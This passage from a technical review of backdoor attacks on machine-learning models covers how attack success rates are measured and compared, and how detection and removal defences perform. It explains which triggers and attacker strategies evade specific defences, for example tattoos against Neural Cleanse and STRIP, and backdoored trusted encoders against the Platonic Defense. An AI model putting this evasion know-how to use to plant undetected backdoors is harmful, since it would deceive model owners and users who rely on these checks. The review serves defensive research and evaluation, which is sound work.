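The number of attackers can matter more than the choice of defence. Three of these studies tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, with the server picking ten of 100 participants per round. The ASR was 0.3% with one malicious participant in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 28% with four in Lian and colleagues', and 84% with ten in *BackFed*. The studies differ in other ways, such as the length of the attack, but a defence that appears to work against one attacker may fail against ten.

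Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can compromise less than 1% of devices. *BackFed* assumes 10%, Herath and colleagues 25%, and Fenaux and colleagues up to 40%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) called for more realistic assumptions about the systems that companies run, although it concentrated on attacks that make a model worse on all inputs.

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024), which also considers attacks that lower overall accuracy, estimates what an attacker would have to spend. It assumes that an attacker pays about $100 to take over each real device and $1 to register each fake participant. Controlling 5% of a network of about 3,400 participants then costs $17,000 with real devices and $179 with fake ones. At the same prices, controlling 10% of a network of a million phones would cost $10 million with real phones, but only about $110,000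 if the network accepted fake ones. A 10% share is therefore hard to believe for a large phone network that checks its devices, but much more plausible for one that anyone can join.

If 20 hospitals train a model together, one dishonest member is already 5% of the participants. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, one was enough to defeat a size limit or Krum, but only when it could see the other members' updates, which a real hospital probably could not.

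## What counts as success in each setting, and can the figures be compared?

An attack success rate (ASR) is easy to define for a classifier, because each output either matches the attacker's label or doesn't, but a lane detector or a robot arm has no single label to check. Abbasi and colleagues extend the definition to the share of triggered inputs on which the intended misbehaviour occurs. Researchers then have to decide for each study what counts as misbehaviour and as one input.

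| Setting | Usual measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a target label | Share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label | How often an honest model gives that label |
| Retrained student model | Loss of accuracy when the trigger is present | Which wrong answers the student gives |
| Lane detector | Rotation angle, or share of points on the false lanes | Whether the vehicle leaves its lane |
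| Object detector | Share of objects or pictures with a wrong, missing or invented box | Whether the error lasts long enough to affect driving |
| Robot, task failure | Share of tasks the robot doesn't complete | Failures that would happen anyway |
| Robot, chosen action | Share of runs that complete the attacker's sequence | Harm from incomplete sequences |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Whether the errors change the meaning |
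| Federated learning | ASR during the attack, and how many rounds it lasts afterwards | What users do to the model after training |
| Quantized model | Behaviour before and after rounding | Rounding methods the study didn't try |

Figures in different rows can't be ranked against each other. For example, Liao and colleagues' 57% on closed roads is a share of lane points, while a 57% ASR for a face-recognition system would be a share of photographs.

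Figures in the same row can also measure different things. Suppose a picture contains four cars and a backdoor hides three of them. *MOBA* (2025), an attack on detectors that use lidar, counts the share of boxes that vanish, so this picture would score 75%. *DETOUR* requires every object of the class to disappear, so the same picture would count as a failure.

Li and colleagues tested the popcorn-container backdoor on robot arms and reported three measures in one table of success rates: how often the task fails, how often the arm stays still, and how often the robot completes the attacker's chosen sequence. The first measure includes ordinary failures that the backdoor didn't cause, and they call for more refined evaluation.

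Yun and colleagues tried to put their nine speech tasks on a common scale. If $m$ is a system's result on a task, $r$ the honest encoder's result on clean speech and $b$ the result of an older method that uses only the energy in each frequency band, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{m-b}{r-b}$$

The formula works for both accuracies and error rates. A score of 1 means the system does as well as the honest encoder, 0 means it does no better than the older method, and a negative score means it does worse. The score depends on the gap between $r$ and $b$, so if the honest encoder is only slightly better than the older method, a small loss of accuracy causes a large drop. The comparison is also uneven for transcription, because a language model had corrected the older method's transcripts but not the encoder's.

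### The baseline trigger effect in a real room

Yun and colleagues' loudspeaker test shows how to separate a backdoor's effect from the ordinary effect of its trigger. They played 204 speech recordings through a loudspeaker one metre from a laptop microphone. A second loudspeaker, one metre away on the opposite side, played the trigger. They transcribed the results with an honest model and a backdoored one, and measured the word error rate:

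$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

| Test | Model | Without trigger | With trigger | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Honest | 11.22% | 13.77% | 2.6 |
| Digital | Backdoored | 11.46% | 99.88% | 88.4 |
| Two loudspeakers | Honest | 15.30% | 24.84% | 9.5 |
| Two loudspeakers | Backdoored | 16.56% | 82.74% | 66.2 |

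If $E$ is the word error rate, the part of the rise that belongs to the backdoor is

$$\big(E_{\text{backdoored}}^{\text{trigger}} - E_{\text{backdoored}}^{\text{clean}}\big) - \big(E_{\text{honest}}^{\text{trigger}} - E_{\text{honest}}^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

This gives about 86 points in the digital test and 57 in the room, so the backdoor lost about a third of its effect over the air. The raw error rates with the trigger, 99.88% and 82.74%, make the loss look much smaller. When one loudspeaker played the speech and trigger together, the result was about 54 points, so separating the two sounds did not weaken the attack.

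The trigger did more harm to the clean model in the room than in the digital test. This may be because the researchers made the trigger about as loud as the speech in the room, but gave it a tenth of the speech's power in their main digital tests. They required that the trigger hardly affect a clean model, and a rise from 15% to 25% comes close to violating that requirement.

Another reasonable correction, used in *BadVLA*, is to divide one model's success rate by the other's instead of subtracting. If we treat one minus the word error rate as the success rate, this formula gives an ASR of 76% for the same four numbers from the room. A paper could therefore correctly report the result of this test as an 83% error rate, a 57-point effect or a 76% success rate. Readers can convert between them only if the paper gives all four numbers.

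Many studies make only half of this comparison. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) attacks models that describe how objects in an image relate to each other. It subtracts from the ASR how often the backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen relation on clean images. This removes the model's ordinary errors but not the effect the trigger would have on any model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs the same triggered images through a backdoored model and a model without a backdoor. This removes the trigger's ordinary effect, but the difference in ASR still includes any general tendency of the backdoored model to choose the target label. The study also compares the two models' accuracy on clean images, which would show part of that tendency.

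### Chance and the number of classes

A model without a backdoor can have a noticeable attack success rate (ASR) even if the trigger has no effect on it. If a test set has ten equally common classes and includes pictures from the target class, about a tenth of the pictures should get the target label. Qi and colleagues found ASRs between 9.3% and 10.0% for 40 networks without backdoors trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For such networks with ImageNet's thousand classes, the ASR was below 0.1%.

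Suppose a share $\pi$ of the test pictures belongs to the target class and all of these keep their correct label. If the backdoor works on a share $s$ of the other pictures, and no others get the target label by mistake, then

$$\text{ASR} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,s$$

An ASR of 60% means that the backdoor changed 56% of the pictures it could change if there are ten equal classes, but only 20% if there are two. The correction matters little for a strong attack with many classes, but it can reduce the success rate of a weak attack on a two-class system to zero.

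The simplest solution is to leave out pictures of the target class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) instead counts only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger. That excludes errors unrelated to the backdoor. But if poisoning has badly damaged the model, the test covers only the inputs it still gets right, so the ASR should be reported with the clean accuracy.

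### What clean accuracy can hide

An attacker can often trade clean accuracy for a higher ASR. Qi and colleagues used a photo filter as the trigger for a VGG-16 network and adjusted how strongly the replaced channels influenced the output. One setting gave an ASR of 92% and a clean accuracy of 63.0%, while another gave an ASR of 18% and a clean accuracy of 70.2%. Without the backdoor, the network's clean accuracy was 73.4%. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack simply because they used different settings.

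A typical result can also hide bad runs. Qi and colleagues attacked ten ResNet-110 networks, and the median loss of clean accuracy was 3.5 percentage points. Three lost more than 20 points, including one that fell from 93% to 28%, while the ASR stayed above 99% in every run. Their introduction gives a loss of 0.02 points for VGG-16, which is the best of ten runs.

Even for a single model, overall accuracy is an average over classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, studied models that someone had tried to repair. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test pictures and its accuracy changes by $R_c$, the overall change is

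$$\Delta A = \sum_c w_c R_c$$

With 100 equally sized classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and small gains in other classes can cancel it out. In one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. An attack can do the same kind of damage. In the first *BadNets* experiments, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell.

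### How much a small physical test can show

Physical tests take more work than digital ones, so they are usually much smaller. To prepare their attack for a camera, Qi and colleagues trained the replacement channels on 125 tilted versions of the trigger, a picture of a phoenix, and varied its size, position and brightness. They then tested the attack on 28 photographs of real triggers in seven scenes. The attacked network gave the target label for 21 of the 28 (75%), and the network without the backdoor gave it for none. With this preparation, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 67.2%, a loss of 6.2 points, compared with a median loss of 1.3 points for digital triggers.

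If a test has $n$ independent trials and a share $p$ of them succeed, one standard 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 21 successes in 28 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 87%. The attack clearly works, since the network without the backdoor had no successes and the upper limit of its interval is only 12%. But if another attack succeeded 60% or 85% of the time in a test of the same size, the difference would be too small to show reliably which attack is better.

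This calculation treats the 28 photographs as independent, and they probably weren't. Photographs of one scene share its background and much of its lighting, so if the trigger works in one of them, it will probably work in the others. Let $m$ be the number of photographs per scene and $\rho$ the correlation between results in the same scene. The photographs are then worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

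independent ones. Qi and colleagues took four photographs per scene on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the 28 photographs are worth about 11 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 46% and 91%. If all the photographs of a scene always gave the same result, there would be only seven independent trials, and the interval would run from 39% to 93%. The true correlation is unknown, but the first interval is likely to be too narrow.

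Video makes the problem worse because ten seconds at 30 frames a second produce 300 pictures of the same trigger in the same place. The 11,800 frames in the T-shirt experiment came from 19 videos, so they are much better evidence about those videos than about how the attack would perform on a new street. *CIS-BA* (2025), another attack on object detectors, reports an ASR near 100% in four real-world videos and about 5% lower in two more with steeper angles and longer distances. Even if the attack had worked perfectly in all six, treating each video as one trial would give an interval from 61% to 100%.

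The 204 speech recordings have the same limitation. They measure the average effect in that room fairly well, but the test used one arrangement of loudspeakers and one microphone, so more recordings there wouldn't show what happens in a car or a noisy office. No formula can make up for untested conditions, so ten photographs in each of ten places are usually more informative than a thousand in one place.

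Comparing success rates also requires knowing the number of trials. Li and colleagues report running all their real-arm evaluations over 200 trials, but they don't say whether that means 200 per attack or 200 in total. The 95% confidence interval for their 50% success rate would be 43% to 57% with 200 trials and about 38% to 62% with a third as many.

### The same attack under other conditions

Rates from separate papers can differ because each team chose settings that suited its own attack. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested how much this matters. In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model together. For example, an insurer might train one with a clinic and a maker of fitness trackers. Each partner turns its own data into features and sends them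 to the insurer, so a dishonest partner can add a trigger to its features during training and afterwards.

Earlier papers often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10. When Zhao and colleagues ran nine attacks with the same network designs and training settings, only two exceeded 80% and three were below 30%. More than half of the earlier papers had no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to rewrite those methods, which may explain some of the drop. But an attack that works only with its creators' settings is a weaker threat than its published success rate suggests.

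The results also varied widely between datasets. One attack had an ASR of 7% on a dataset with 18 classes and 99% on one with two. Part of this gap comes from the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues averaged the ASR over all possible target classes. If the test includes target-class examples, a model without a backdoor has an average ASR of exactly one divided by the number of classes, which is 5.6% with 18 classes and 50% with two.

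One of the nine attacks, BAEVFL, scored 5.56% with 18 classes and 33.33% with three, which are exactly the chance levels. Either the trigger did nothing, or it always produced the same class regardless of the attacker's target. The second case would give an ASR of 100% for one target and zero for the rest, which also averages to chance. In tests on a four-class dataset, nearly all the attacks worked best when the target was the most common class, so reporting results for only that target can make an attack look much stronger.

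When training stops can matter just as much. On the three-class dataset, BAEVFL's ASR fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive passes through the data and was back at 100% two passes later, so testing only the final model could have given either figure.

Dao and colleagues, who built the *BackFed* benchmark for ordinary federated learning, also found errors in earlier code. Most attacks added the trigger after the software rescaled the image's pixel values, although a real trigger is in the image before that step. The code for A3FL, the attack with an optimised trigger, also allowed pixel values that no real image can have. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became much weaker. Neurotoxin's code used the same poisoned data for both training and testing.

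*BackFed* also shows why one number can't describe an attack that changes over time. With a fixed trigger, the ASR late in the attack was similar whether the server used plain averaging (58%) or the median (60%), but it then stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with averaging and six with the median.

### What a comparable report needs

For someone else to compare an attack with another one, or judge the risk to their own system, a report should include:

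- The attacker's access, including any labels, model details or control of training that the attack needs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, making the attacker's labels 20% less accurate could lower the ASR by more than 25%.
- The poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples.
- Clean accuracy for the same model that produced the ASR, both overall and for each class.
- An honest model's results on the same inputs, with and without the trigger.
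- Physical tests in places and with devices that the training data didn't include, with the number of separate scenes as well as photographs.
- False activations, measured on clean inputs and on objects or sounds that resemble the trigger.
- Results after the victim's own processing, such as cropping, retraining or rounding.
- The spread of results over repeated training runs and different target labels, such as the ten that Wenger and colleagues tried.

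Recent benchmarks cover parts of this list. *BackFed* keeps the attacker's share of participants and the poisoning rate fixed, and continues training after the attack stops. Li and colleagues' AttackVLA measures how well each backdoored robot model works without the trigger, and includes some tests on a real robot arm. In BVBench, Zhao and colleagues ask for results by target class, over several random seeds and stages of training, and when the attacker's knowledge is less accurate.

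*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which measures how easy backdoors are to detect, records the poisoning rate, target class, random seed and poisoned examples for every run, so other researchers can trace an average back to the individual runs. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tests models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. Its attacks have a success rate above 90% in most scenarios at a poisoning rate of 1% when they use a text trigger, either alone or with an image trigger.

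The most important missing measurement is how an honest model, one that nobody attacked, responds to the trigger. It isn't among the standard measures of *BackFed*, AttackVLA or BVBench, or in the list of what *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* records. BVBench's main table gives the accuracy of honest models but leaves their ASR blank. Reporting the ASR would have shown which attacks did no better than chance, and it would have taken little extra work because the researchers had already trained the honest models.

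Physical conditions are the other weak point. Of *BackFed*, AttackVLA and BVBench, only AttackVLA includes physical tests, all on one type of robot arm. *BadCLIP++* describes its camera test in more detail than most studies. It names the two phones, an iPhone 15 and a Mate 70, and uses the digitally trained models without further adjustment, which makes the test easier to repeat.

### Evidence of use outside research

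Researchers produced all of these success rates by attacking models they had set up themselves. Qi and colleagues, for instance, ran their attacks only in their laboratory. The figures estimate what an attacker could achieve with a given kind of access, but they don't show how often anyone tries. The poisoning incidents that NIST documents don't show this either, since NIST calls none of them a backdoor.

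A suspicious pattern in a deployed model would not be enough to prove an attack, because a model that nobody has poisoned can have the same kind of weakness. Tao and colleagues found such natural backdoors. An investigator would need further evidence, such as the poisoned examples, a file that differs from the publisher's copy, or malicious training code. The model's owner may have none of these if it came from someone else.

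## Which defences still work when the setting changes?

Five defences from 2018 and 2019 appear in most backdoor research. Researchers first tested them on classifiers with digital triggers. Each looks for a side effect that such backdoors usually have but that may be missing in other settings.

### Five standard defences

Neural Cleanse looks for a label that is suspiciously easy to reach. For each label $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image:

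$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f((1-m)\circ x + m\circ\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $m$ marks the area of the patch, $\Delta$ is its pattern, and the last term penalises large patches. If most labels need a patch of about 100 pixels and one needs only 20, that label is probably the attacker's target. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that the model has a list of labels to check.

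Activation Clustering compares the training images that share a label. It records how strongly the model's neurons respond to each image and sorts the images into groups. A small, separate group is suspicious, because the model may be recognising a trigger in those images instead of the usual features. Spectral Signatures does much the same with a score. If $h(x)$ is an image's features, $\bar h$ the average for its label and $v$ the direction in which the features vary most, the score is

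$$\big((h(x)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender removes the images that score highest. Both methods need the training data. They assume that poisoned images cause clearly different activity inside the model, and that they are a minority of the images with their label.

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with several random clean ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. Predictions should vary for an ordinary image, while a strong trigger should keep producing the target label. STRIP therefore rejects an input if its predictions vary too little. This test assumes that the trigger stays visible after blending.

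Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least on clean images, then retrains the model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy. It assumes the backdoor uses neurons that clean images don't need, and that the owner has some data they can trust. It does not detect whether the model had a backdoor.

### Tests on physical triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested four of these defences on their face-recognition networks. They left out Fine-Pruning because it needs photographs known to be clean, which an owner whose data comes from an attacker may not have. In the table, the Neural Cleanse column gives the share of backdoored networks it flagged. The STRIP column gives the average share of triggered inputs it caught, and the other columns give the average share of poisoned photographs each method caught.

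| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small patches. A bandana covers much of the face, so a patch that imitates it doesn't have to be that small, and the method doesn't detect it. Size doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse also missed every tattoo, because the tattoos are small.

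STRIP failed because it blends two photographs, which makes real objects fade. Unlike a bright digital square, a thin tattoo isn't visible in the blend, so the network's predictions vary as they would for a clean face. Wenger and colleagues had set STRIP to reject 5% of clean inputs, so catching 11% of the outline tattoos is only slightly better than the 5% that random rejection would catch.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures assume that triggered photographs activate different neurons from clean ones, and this assumption did not hold. The correlation between the network's activity on clean and triggered photographs was 0.33 to 0.86, depending on the trigger and the layer. Wenger and colleagues think the activity is correlated because the network already has features for real objects. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain why the defences failed, because sunglasses had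 the lowest correlation in both layers measured and neither method caught noticeably more of the sunglasses photographs than of those with other triggers.

The amount of poison may matter as much. At a poisoning rate of 25%, about 143 poisoned photographs shared the target label with roughly 43 clean ones. The poisoned photographs were the majority, so a method that looks for a small, odd group would tend to pick out the clean ones. Activation Clustering did flag a larger share of the clean photographs (58% to 74%) than of the poisoned ones. Both methods might do better against an attacker who used less poison. In this test, an owner could also have noticed that one person had more than four times as many photographs as anyone else.

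When Wenger and colleagues deleted the photographs that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the network, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by less than 2%. About 80 poisoned photographs would have remained, more than the 50 that Xue and colleagues needed for their attack.

### Tests on pre-trained image models

A developer can't use Neural Cleanse to find a latent backdoor in a teacher model, because the teacher has no label for the attacker's target. Yao and colleagues therefore ran it on the face recognition student model, where it produced a patch that looked very different from the real trigger. They suggest that Neural Cleanse misses the attacker's change at a hidden layer because it searches from the image to the final label.

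This shows that Neural Cleanse didn't recover the trigger, but it might still have detected the backdoor. The real trigger covered 4% of the image and worked every time, so there was a small patch that produced the target label. If the search had found a different patch of similar size, Neural Cleanse could have flagged the student model. Yao and colleagues don't report whether it did.

Fine-Pruning had no useful effect on the teacher. On the student, it began to lower the attack success rate only after removing a quarter of the neurons, and clean accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%. This is probably because the latent trigger produces features similar to the target's own, so the backdoor depends on neurons that the student also uses to recognise that person.

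Blurring the input worked somewhat better, since it damages the trigger's computed pattern. But in Yao and colleagues' tests, blurring the images enough to bring the attack success rate below 20% also cut clean accuracy from about 92% to below 65%. Blurring would probably be even less effective against ordinary objects used as triggers, since sunglasses and bandanas still worked in Wenger and colleagues' blurred photographs.

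Retraining enough layers was the only defence that removed the latent backdoor. To decide how many to retrain, Yao and colleagues suggest simulating the attack on the downloaded teacher model to find the earliest layer an attacker could plausibly use.

Retraining doesn't always remove a backdoor from an encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an attack that gives every triggered picture the features of one chosen image. Its average attack success rate was still 94% after retraining on 30,000 clean pictures. The attack also has no target class for Neural Cleanse to search for.

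### Tests on a speech encoder

Yun and colleagues used a transcription task to test three defences against FAB, their attack on speech encoders. The table shows the word error rate after they pruned different shares of the neurons.

| Neurons removed | Clean speech | Speech with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

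At 60% pruning, the trigger adds only about 14 points to the error rate, down from 87, but the system makes twice as many mistakes on ordinary speech as it did before. Few owners would accept that to guard against an attack that may never happen.

Yun and colleagues also tried deleting a share of the short slices of audio before transcription, but this made the results worse. With 40% of the slices deleted, the error rate was 83% on clean speech and nearly 100% with the trigger. The trigger overlaps the speech, so deleting slices removes words along with it.

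Extensive retraining removed most of the backdoor. The usual recipe for this task uses 25,000 weight updates and ten hours of labelled speech. Yun and colleagues made 80,000 larger updates, which took about 12.8 times as long, and used up to 100 hours of speech. With 80 hours or more, the error rate on triggered speech fell below 20%, compared with about 14% for an encoder without a backdoor given the same trigger.

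The attacker can partly counter this by using more data too. Doubling the speech used to plant the backdoor, from about 100 to 200 hours, restored some of the backdoor's effect when the developer retrained on 60 hours or less, but not when the developer used much more.

The larger obstacle is that a developer has to repeat the retraining for every task built on the encoder. Yun and colleagues say that transcription is the only one of the nine tasks with that much labelled speech. They didn't test defences designed for image and text models, which they judged unsuitable because those defences require a target class. It is therefore unknown whether an adapted version would work.

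### Removing the trigger from a robot's view

In the industrial-arm study, Zhang and colleagues left the robot's model unchanged and tried to remove the trigger from the camera image before the model could respond to it. Their defence uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image matter for the task, such as the screws and containers. It then checks which other parts the model attends to. A mug at the edge of the table shouldn't affect how the arm sorts screws, so if the model attends to it, the defence edits the mug's pixels out of the image.

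They compared this with fine-tuning the model on three amounts of clean data. Each row gives the result of five sorting runs with the trigger present.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Robot completed its task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 4% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 8% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Removing suspicious objects | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five successes against none is unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs. In the last row, oddly, the attack succeeded once and yet the robot completed its task every time. The robot may have dropped a screw and picked it up again, though the paper doesn't say so. The defence was also fast enough for factory work. In a test on a small computer of the kind that might be attached to a robot, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it.

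The method depends on the trigger lying outside the work area. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew this could put the trigger on a screw or on the arm, where the defence doesn't change the image. They expect such triggers to be less reliable because the moving arm would often hide them, and they suggest using depth cameras to look for unusual surfaces, but they tested neither idea.

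Other robot attacks suggest this is a serious gap. Huang and colleagues used the cup that the arm had to pick up as the trigger, and Guo and colleagues used a starting pose, which leaves no object to remove. Zhang and colleagues also say their defence doesn't cover trigger phrases in the robot's instructions.

### Newer defences and attackers who know about them

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers design new ones to evade it. A fair test therefore includes an attacker who knows how the defence works, and recent papers differ in how thoroughly they test against one.

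In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) adapted the search used in Neural Cleanse to real objects. Their method first computes a pattern that makes the network output the suspected target label. This pattern need not resemble a real object. The method then takes pictures of hats, sunglasses, masks, bow ties and false moustaches, finds where each one best matches the pattern, and pastes it there on clean faces to test whether the label changes.

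In tests on 50 backdoored networks, the method's top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying every object in many positions. For triggers made of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the figure was only 20%, but the objects the method found still activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average.

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. At the chosen threshold, the method flagged 94% of backdoored networks and half of the clean ones. If one downloaded network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged networks would have one. Raj and colleagues argue that accidental weaknesses in clean networks cause the false alarms. That may be true, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. The test used ten networks of each kind, so the 94% rate is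 hard to explain unless the test was repeated.

Their triggers were pictures pasted onto faces, and they report no test against an informed attacker. Such an attacker could choose an object unlike anything in the collection, such as a face tattoo.

For pre-trained encoders, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, use an image generator. They train it to draw a picture from the encoder's features alone, then compare the drawing with the original. If the trigger has given a photograph of a dog the features of a banana, the generator draws a banana and the mismatch exposes the attack. A separate, trusted encoder, $\phi$, makes the comparison. With $G$ for the generator and $s$ for cosine similarity, the score is

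$$s\big(\phi(x),\; \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

and a low score suggests a trigger. Against seven attacks, DEFUSE caught 76% to 98% of triggered images, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged really did have a trigger. In a harder test, where only 1% of the data had a trigger, it was effective against just one of the attacks.

Chen and colleagues did test an informed attacker, who adds a faint pattern to each triggered image to make the drawing match. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78. The AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Adding random noise to the images before checking them raised the AUROC to 0.90. They don't report what happens when the attacker also prepares for the noise, so their claim that DEFUSE withstands informed attackers is too strong. But this attacker has to compute a new pattern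 for every image, which would be very difficult with a physical object in front of a camera.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, compares the suspicious encoder directly with trusted ones. Large encoders trained separately by different groups tend to represent the same pictures as similar. The defence learns the normal pattern of agreement on clean images and treats strong disagreement as a sign of a trigger. It can also replace the suspicious features with ones consistent with the trusted encoders' output. Across seven attacks on image encoders, this lowered the average ASR from 99% to 3% and raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from under 1% to 66%. The worst result was an ASR of 18%, against the Noisy-Alignment attack.

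Chen and colleagues also let their informed attacker plant backdoors in some of the trusted encoders. With four trusted encoders, the ASR was 0% when all were clean and 100% when all had backdoors. In between, it depended mostly on SigLIP2. If SigLIP2 was clean, the ASR stayed below 4% even when the other three had backdoors. If only SigLIP2 had a backdoor, the ASR was 26%, and a backdoor in one more encoder raised it to between 46% and 78%. A user therefore can't assume that a majority of clean encoders is enough. Chen and colleagues did not test triggers designed to mislead clean encoders as well.

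Both defences require at least one encoder that the user trusts. A user who has one could often build on it and avoid the suspicious encoder, so these methods make most sense when the suspicious encoder can do something the trusted one can't. But comparing the two encoders may also work least well in those cases. A general-purpose encoder might produce similar outputs for photographs of two different people, in which case the comparison wouldn't reveal a trigger that causes one employee to be identified as another. The experiments used general object categories and digital triggers, so they didn't test this.

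### Checking where models and data came from

None of these methods reliably finds a backdoor in every setting, so another approach is to control who can insert one. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking the origin and integrity of model files as well as cleaning the data, because an attacker who edits the weights may leave no trace in the training set.

A digital signature lets a user confirm that a file came from a particular publisher and hasn't changed since. This stops a stranger from passing off a backdoored copy as the original of a well-known model. It doesn't protect users from a publisher who signs a backdoored model, whether deliberately or because they unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. The signature also covers only the published file, so someone still has to test the installed version.

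If the owner of the training data records who supplied each photograph, one suspicious example can lead to all the others from the same person. That could have helped in Wenger and colleagues' test, where Spectral Signatures caught less than half of the poisoned data. The owner could have removed everything from the people whose photographs Spectral Signatures flagged most often, then retrained the network. This would also remove some honest data, and false alarms would make it harder to be sure whom to remove.

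Records of where data came from are a much weaker defence for text from the public web, where anyone can edit a page and the model's owner may know only the page's address. In federated learning, the server never sees the data, so it has to rely on checking the participants and limiting their updates. A record also shows only who supplied an example, and the owner has no reason to investigate when the labels look right and the changes are too faint to see, as in the clean-label attacks on faces.
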